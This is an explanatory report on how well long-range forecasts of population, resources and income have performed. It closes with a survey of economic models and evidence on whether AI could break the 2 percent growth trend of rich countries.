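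Some population projections started from inaccurate estimates of the current population. Nigeria's 1991 census lowered estimates of its population by almost 30 percent, so every earlier projection for Nigeria had started far too high. Migration caused other large errors. In the Middle East and North Africa, where migration is especially hard to predict, 25-year projections were off by almost 25 percent on average.

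Better data and methods have improved population forecasts less than one might expect. The National Research Council found that UN forecasts improved during the 1950s and 1960s but only slightly after that. Keilman (2008), in *European Demographic Forecasts Have Not Become More Accurate*, found no improvement over 25 years in the official forecasts of 14 European countries.

The UN has continued to lower its long-range figures as birth rates fall. In 2019 it projected that the world's population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s (Our World in Data, *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years*, 2023). Its 2024 revision lowered the peak slightly, to about 10.3 billion. The UN has mostly overestimated fertility in the past, which is some reason to expect further cuts. Sub-Saharan Africa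 was an exception, because women there had somewhat more children than the longer projections assumed.

### What *The Limits to Growth* said

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. The study used a computer model called World3. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) lists population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution among the model's main variables.

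World3 is built from feedback loops. Some speed growth up, because more people have more children and more factories produce more goods to invest in new factories. Others slow it down. As miners use up the best deposits, each tonne of metal takes more machinery to extract, so less is left to invest elsewhere. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives. These slowing effects come late, since pollution can take years to do its damage and a young population keeps growing long after birth rates fall. In many runs, population and output therefore grow beyond what the planet can support and then fall.

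Exponential growth makes the size of the resource matter less than most people expect. If use grows at a steady rate g, and reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, they will last:

ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g years

*The Limits to Growth* gave oil as one example. Known reserves would have lasted 31 years at the current rate of use, but only 20 years if use grew by 3.9 percent a year. With five times the reserves and the same growth in use, oil would have lasted 50 years.

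Critics have often quoted the 20-year figure as a failed prediction that oil would run out by about 1990. It was a calculation of how long oil would last if use kept growing and nobody found more. The book included the 50-year figure to allow for expected discoveries. It did not present collapse as certain. In the "standard run", which continued past policies, industry declines in the twenty-first century as resources become scarce. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. In other runs, people limit births and industrial growth early enough to prevent the decline. Like the International Energy Agency's outlooks, these were scenarios without probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score.

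### Comparing the scenarios with data

Several researchers have checked which scenario the world has followed. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) reports that Graham Turner found the standard run fitted best, both with thirty years of data in 2008 and with forty years in 2012.

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from a 2005 version of the model with newer data. Two scenarios fitted best, and neither had been the best fit in earlier comparisons. Growth stops within about a decade of the study in both, but only one ends in collapse, caused by pollution. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though Herrington wrote that the differences in fit were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant".

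The main objection to all such comparisons is that the scenarios have similar curves until the turning point, so earlier data are weak evidence for one over another. Suppose a collapse scenario puts industrial output in 2020 at 103, a stable one puts it at 100, and the measurement has a standard error of 5. A measured value of exactly 103 is only 1.2 times as likely under the collapse scenario as under the stable one. Someone who gave the two scenarios even odds beforehand should now give collapse about 54 percent. A forecaster who had extended the growth of the 1960s could also have matched much of the data without expecting any collapse.

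Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out that World3's assumptions about non-renewable resources and lasting pollution are hard to test with the available data. These are the model's most important assumptions, because resources and pollution end growth in its collapse scenarios.

Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted World3's settings to match the data better. The largest changes were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how slowly pollution spreads and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. Because the researchers used past data to choose the settings, the close fit to those data is not an out-of-sample test. The result does show that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact settings of the older version, but it could still depend on the model's structure.

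The model's projections can soon be tested. An article on the website Resilience dates the start of the decline to the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. The OECD's June forecast was that world output would grow by 2.8 percent in 2026. Total output isn't the same as industrial output, and a delay of a few years would not refute the model. But if industrial output per person is still rising in the late 2030s, both the standard run and the recalibrated version will have failed.

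### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

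World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Their combined real price fell by about 58 percent, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

The choice of decade helped Simon. Metals were expensive in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and prices that start unusually high tend to fall back. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Simon would have won only about four times in ten. That figure is rough, because the periods overlap and the data contain only about ten separate decades.

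Simon's win is therefore weak evidence that resources always become cheaper, and Ehrlich's better record in other decades is weak evidence that they become scarce. Neither bears much on *The Limits to Growth*, whose standard run did not project industrial decline by 1990. The wager is more useful as an example of a well-made forecast. Simon and Ehrlich agreed on the goods, the date and the measure, so both knew who had won.

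### Why forecasts of income need wide intervals

An income forecast should give a range that widens with the horizon, for the same reasons as a forecast of technology costs. If growth varies independently from year to year around a fixed average, the basic error formula for technology costs also applies to income. The variance from misjudging the average grows with the square of the horizon, so it eventually exceeds the variance from yearly fluctuations. The table assumes yearly variation of 3 percentage points and a 50-year record.

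| Years ahead | Typical error in average growth, points a year | Typical error in income, as a factor | Share of variance from the uncertain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 17 percent |
| 25 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 33 percent |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.68 | 67 percent |

Forecasts of average growth become more accurate over longer periods, because good and bad years partly cancel out. But the level of income becomes harder to forecast, because even a small error in the growth rate compounds. Beyond fifty years, uncertainty about the average growth rate adds more to the uncertainty in income than all the yearly fluctuations combined.

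These ranges are still too narrow if average growth can change, as it did when rich countries slowed after the early 1970s. Uncertainty about the average then becomes the main source of forecast error sooner.

### Six forecasting models over 10, 25 and 50 years

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how often forecast intervals contain the actual outcome. They used ten economic variables, including growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates, for up to 18 countries each. Most series run from the 1870s to 2020. They used the first 48 years of each series to forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise.

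Each model gave a 68 percent interval, which should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. Three of the models were simple. The other three, from *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016), use only the slow movements in the data, not the short-lived ups and downs. The table covers the six variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth and inflation. It shows how often the intervals contained the outcome in the median series, and how wide they were at 25 years compared with those of the simplest model.

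| What the model assumes | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years vary independently around a fixed average | 50 percent | 42 percent | 27 percent | 1.0 |
| Slow swings around a fixed average | 64 | 58 | 49 | 1.4 |
| Part of each year's gap from the average carries over | 70 | 66 | 54 | 1.5 |
| The data determine how long swings last | 73 | 67 | 58 | 1.7 |
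| Slow swings with no fixed average | 77 | 86 | 92 | 5.8 |
| The latest value is the best forecast | 95 | 98 | 100 | 14.3 |

The simplest model was badly overconfident. The last two were right too often because their intervals were too wide. The two models that let past gaps partly carry over came close to 68 percent at 10 and 25 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

For income growth alone, Lunsford and West (2024) report in *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* that intervals from the model that carries over part of each year's gap contained the outcome a median of 70 percent of the time at 10 years, 72 percent at 25 and 58 percent at 50. At 50 years, the intervals contained the outcome no more than 33 percent of the time in a quarter of the series, and at least 76 percent of the time in another quarter.

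Variables without a clear average to return to, such as interest rates, needed a different model. The best forecast was usually the latest value, and the outcome fell within its intervals 70 percent of the time at 10 years and 72 percent at 25 years. A forecaster must decide in advance whether a variable has a normal level, because the wrong choice makes the interval far too narrow or far too wide.

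The test covers too little history to show much about 50-year forecasts. Each series contains only two separate 50-year forecasts, and the same wars and depressions affected most of the countries. Nearly all the countries are also rich today, so survivorship bias may make income look more predictable than it is.

### Income a century ahead

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) combines data from 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It models each country's income as a worldwide trend plus a gap from that trend. In the model, the gap closes very slowly, and the estimated time for half of it to close ranges from 78 to 502 years. These figures are from the 2019 version of the paper, and the final version appeared in 2022 as *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*.

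The model's 67 percent interval for average annual growth in US income per person is 0.6 to 2.7 percent over the next 50 years and 0.7 to 2.6 percent over the next 100. Over the century, income per person would double at the low end of the 100-year range and grow thirteenfold at the high end.

Combining data from different countries usually narrowed the forecast intervals and prevented some absurd forecasts. When Müller and colleagues used only South Korea's record, their central forecast was that Koreans would be more than six times as rich as Americans in a hundred years. When the model also uses data from other countries, its forecasts show fast-growing countries slowing down, much as Pritchett and Summers expect.

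The model's hindcast from 1977 was too optimistic about many countries' positions relative to the worldwide trend, and roughly half of the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the forecast range. Hindcasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated, but they covered only 20 or 30 years.

No hindcast can check the hundred-year intervals, and their width depends partly on judgement. More than a century of data provide almost no information about how much the worldwide growth rate drifts, so the economists had to assume a plausible amount. When they assumed more drift, the intervals widened and the central forecast fell.

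Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, reached a similar result for the world as a whole. Their median forecast for growth in income per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Growth within one standard deviation of the median, 1.0 to 3.2 percent, would make average income in 2100 between 2.4 and 17 times its 2010 level. They considered growth much more uncertain than existing forecasts implied. Müller and colleagues' 67 percent interval for the world over a century is nearly the same, at 1.1 to 3.0 percent. The two estimates are not fully independent, however, because Christensen and colleagues relied partly on Müller and Watson's method, along with a survey of experts.

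### Why population is easiest and resources are hardest

Population is the most predictable of the three, followed by income and then resources. Projections of a country's population twenty years ahead have missed by about 12 percent on average. Pritchett and Summers' standard error for twenty-year growth, 1.6 percentage points a year, implies a typical error in income of about 25 percent. The metals in the Ehrlich–Simon wager lost 58 percent of their value in only ten years, although one decade is a very small sample. In Mullins's collection of old forecasts, those about population also succeeded more often than those about economics.

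Population changes slowly because most people live for many decades, and demographers can already count the people who will be adults in twenty years. Income is also somewhat stable, since rich countries tend to stay rich, but nobody can count future inventions, reforms or financial crises. Resource prices are even harder to forecast because they can move sharply when demand slightly exceeds supply, then fall when high prices lead miners to open new mines and buyers to find substitutes. A model of physical scarcity avoids forecasting prices, but it requires estimates of how much of a resource is left and when pollution will begin to cause damage.

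Population forecasts lose much of their advantage once they depend on the children of people not yet born. In 2019 the UN projected that China would have nearly 1.1 billion people in 2100, but within five years it had cut that figure by roughly 40 percent. Income is even harder to forecast over such a long period. Müller and colleagues' 67 percent intervals for a country's annual growth rate over a century are 2.2 percentage points wide on average, so income at the top of the range is about nine times income at the bottom.

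## Whether AI will break the growth trend of the richest countries

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could push growth far above that rate within decades, or even years. Others expect growth to stay near 2 percent for a long time. The two groups are extrapolating from different past trends.

### Which trend to extend

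Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, starts from the American growth rate, which stayed near 2 percent through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises the article, suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. A desktop computer now gives people about 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s. Someone who had foreseen that in 1970 might have wrongly predicted explosive economic growth. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth.

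Growth has not been steady over thousands of years. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of history, world population grew faster the larger it was. He reasoned that more people have more ideas, and that better technology then feeds more people. As evidence, he compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

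If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 2,000 years in total. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a curve of this kind to 12,000 years of world output. In his median projection, output became infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that growth can be unstable, not as a literal forecast.

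The very long record of economic growth is weak evidence for when growth might accelerate, because most of the early figures are guesses and there is only one world history to test the curve on. The pattern also broke in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year and then fell because richer people chose to have fewer children. Higher output no longer produced more people to have ideas. AI could restore that link if companies can spend their income on more AI systems that do research.

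Other forecasters extrapolate from recent progress in AI. One common measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower pace, it more than triples each year. But the record covers only a few years, and the tasks come from software and research rather than the whole economy.

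Choosing between these trends is a reference class problem. Forecasters who use the 2 percent record treat AI as another invention like electricity, while those who use the longer record allow for changes like the Industrial Revolution, which raised the growth rate itself.

### How growth could feed on itself

In standard growth models, progress depends on how much research people do and how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

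growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ at 1 and β at 3. With these values, once technology has doubled, it takes 2³ = 8 times as much research to keep it improving at the same rate. For technology to keep improving by 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year, and no country can increase its number of human researchers that fast forever.

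AI could remove this limit, because a company can add AI researchers by buying more chips. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more research, and the research improves technology again, including the AI that does the research. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent. Growth speeds up if:

λ × e > β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3, and technology doubles. Research effort must then rise eightfold to keep the growth rate constant. If e is 2, research effort rises only fourfold, so the growth rate halves. If e is 4, it rises sixteenfold, so the growth rate doubles.

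Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out a fuller condition for explosive growth when several kinds of research help one another, as when better chips make software research more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if this technological feedback and the extra research that higher output pays for together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led within six years to a "singularity", the point where growth becomes infinite. In practice, shortages of energy, materials or something else outside the model would stop growth before that point.

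Automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the work. This surprisingly low threshold depends on estimates of diminishing returns that are based on human research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that in the usual models, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion, however many there already are. But a million AI researchers might not find a million useful things to do at once. An explosion is still likely once AI automates research, according to the article, but it could take longer.

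Automating research may matter less for growth than automating other work. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could build more machines, whereas automating research alone might not be enough. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a similar case from American data, in which private research accounts for about 10 percent of productivity growth and spending on other labour is about 20 times spending on research labour.

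### Tasks that stay hard to automate

The main reply is that the tasks AI cannot do, which economists call weak links, will hold back the rest. The idea goes back to another 1993 paper by Kremer, partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded because a rubber seal failed. The shuttle's other parts, however good, could not make up for the seal.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

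output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| σ | Free software (s = 2 percent) | Free cognitive work (s = one third) | Everything but the last 5 percent |
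|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by only about 19 percent, less than ten years of ordinary growth. At 0.75, it would more than triple output, so much of the dispute depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI. The calculation also leaves out what people freed from cognitive work would produce in other jobs.

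Jones and Tonetti also simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth in income per person rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income would then become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

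The faster path already looks too fast, since it begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, well above what followed. The slower path depends on a fragile measurement, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each period. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When they halved the rate of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary, and its figures have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

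Believers in explosive growth accept that bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives some reason to take fast automation seriously (see the scores below). The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, based on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

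Tadepalli applied the weak-link idea to AI research, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly. It also has to get more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Both improvements need a return above 1, meaning that doubling all past research effort more than doubles the result.

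Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the simulations, but this result is about AI research rather than the economy. The model also leaves out the chips needed to train new systems and run experiments, and a shortage of them could stop the process.

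### Acemoglu's small estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, whose work on colonial institutions appears above, published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms would profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on them, about 14.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7 percent in total over ten years

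That is less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast for about 2034, so it is too early to score, but its inputs are out of date. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, note that the low estimates consider only systems such as GPT-4, a model from 2023. AI use has also spread quickly. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. (Using AI for a task may save far less than handing it over, so this is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.)

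Updating the inputs to Acemoglu's calculation would not by itself produce explosive growth. If firms handed 20 percent of tasks to AI with the same average saving, productivity would rise by 2.9 percent over the decade, or about 0.3 points a year. For a much larger gain, AI would have to save far more on each task or speed up research, an effect the calculation leaves out.

### How forecasts about AI have fared

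Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran a tournament on threats to human survival. It included some short-range questions, such as when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and subject experts had given it 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores on the question were 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

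Across four resolved questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but in the same tournament they expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Todd found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

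Todd's own forecasts show why so many people were wrong. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or fall back to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between. Such regression to the mean works well in forecasts for booming countries, but here extrapolating the faster trend in full would have been more accurate.

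Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the boldest predictions, so its list probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. Todd's results aren't a random sample either. Many of the benchmark scores rose because of the same improvements in AI, so dozens of misses may reflect one large forecasting error.

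Forecasters also expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, much sooner than they used to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to believe, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to 15 years, but many researchers evidently expect economic change to lag far behind AI's abilities.

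Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

### What the output figures show

American productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work in businesses outside farming, has improved, but not dramatically. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate of growth that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised it to 4.9 percent, the fastest growth since 2020. A single quarter's figure means little, because quarterly growth fluctuates and statisticians revise their estimates.

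| Period | Productivity growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4 |

Growth since 2019 has been well above its rate in the previous twelve years but almost the same as the average since 1947. AI may have contributed, but a return to the average after a weak period would look the same, and much of the improvement came before most firms used the new AI systems. In manufacturing, productivity fell slightly over the past year.

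Total output is not growing unusually fast either. Business output has risen by 2.7 percent a year since late 2019, and in June the OECD expected the whole American economy to grow by 2.0 percent in 2026.

These figures measure economic output, so they are compatible with rapid progress in AI's abilities. A system that goes from solving a third of a set of mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them adds nothing to output until someone uses it to produce something people pay for. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, were together earning revenue at a rate of 100 billion dollars a year, more than superforecasters had expected them to reach by December. That is only about 0.3 percent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. The benefit to users can be larger than the price they pay, and if AI helped to cure diseases, output statistics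 would miss much of the value of longer, healthier lives.

### What the next few years could show

Some of these forecasts are much easier to test than others. Suppose that yearly productivity growth varies at random by about 1.5 percentage points around its average, and that we know the old average exactly. To detect a lasting change at two standard errors, we need about this many years of data:

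years = (2 × 1.5 ÷ change in growth)²

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 900 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern, by 2075 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 18 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern, by 2030 | 4 | less than 1 |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 28 | less than 1 |

Output statistics will therefore never confirm Acemoglu's figure directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth over the past year from 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to 2.4 percent, a change three times as large as the effect he predicts. It would be more practical to check his inputs by measuring how many tasks firms hand to AI and how much they save.

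Two or three years of growth above 6 percent around 2030 would be strong evidence that the 2 percent trend had broken, unless they followed a recession. A few years at 3 percent would not be strong evidence, because American productivity grew at about that rate from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, as the internet spread, and then slowed.

Some signs of a break in the trend could appear before growth changes. Better data on how quickly AI systems get more research out of the same chips would change Tadepalli's estimate most. Progress became self-sustaining in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of those gains differ by a factor of about ten. Another sign would be AI taking over research outside software, since the simulation by Davidson and colleagues needs some automation there too.

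Workers' share of income is also worth watching, because full automation would push it towards zero. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent of business output, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it had been falling since about 2000, long before current AI, so a further slow decline would be only weak evidence that AI was replacing workers.

The weak-link view would gain support if AI could do most computer-based work by the early 2030s, firms used it widely, and growth still stayed near 2 percent. Spending should then shift towards tasks that remain hard to automate, such as nursing and building repairs, while AI services become cheap and make up a small share of the economy. If firms had hardly adopted AI, slow growth would show only that adoption takes time.

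However, slow growth could not rule out an eventual explosion. Jones and Tonetti extended the past pattern of automation into two futures, one where machines eventually do every task and growth explodes, and another where people always do some tasks and growth falls to a low rate. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years.
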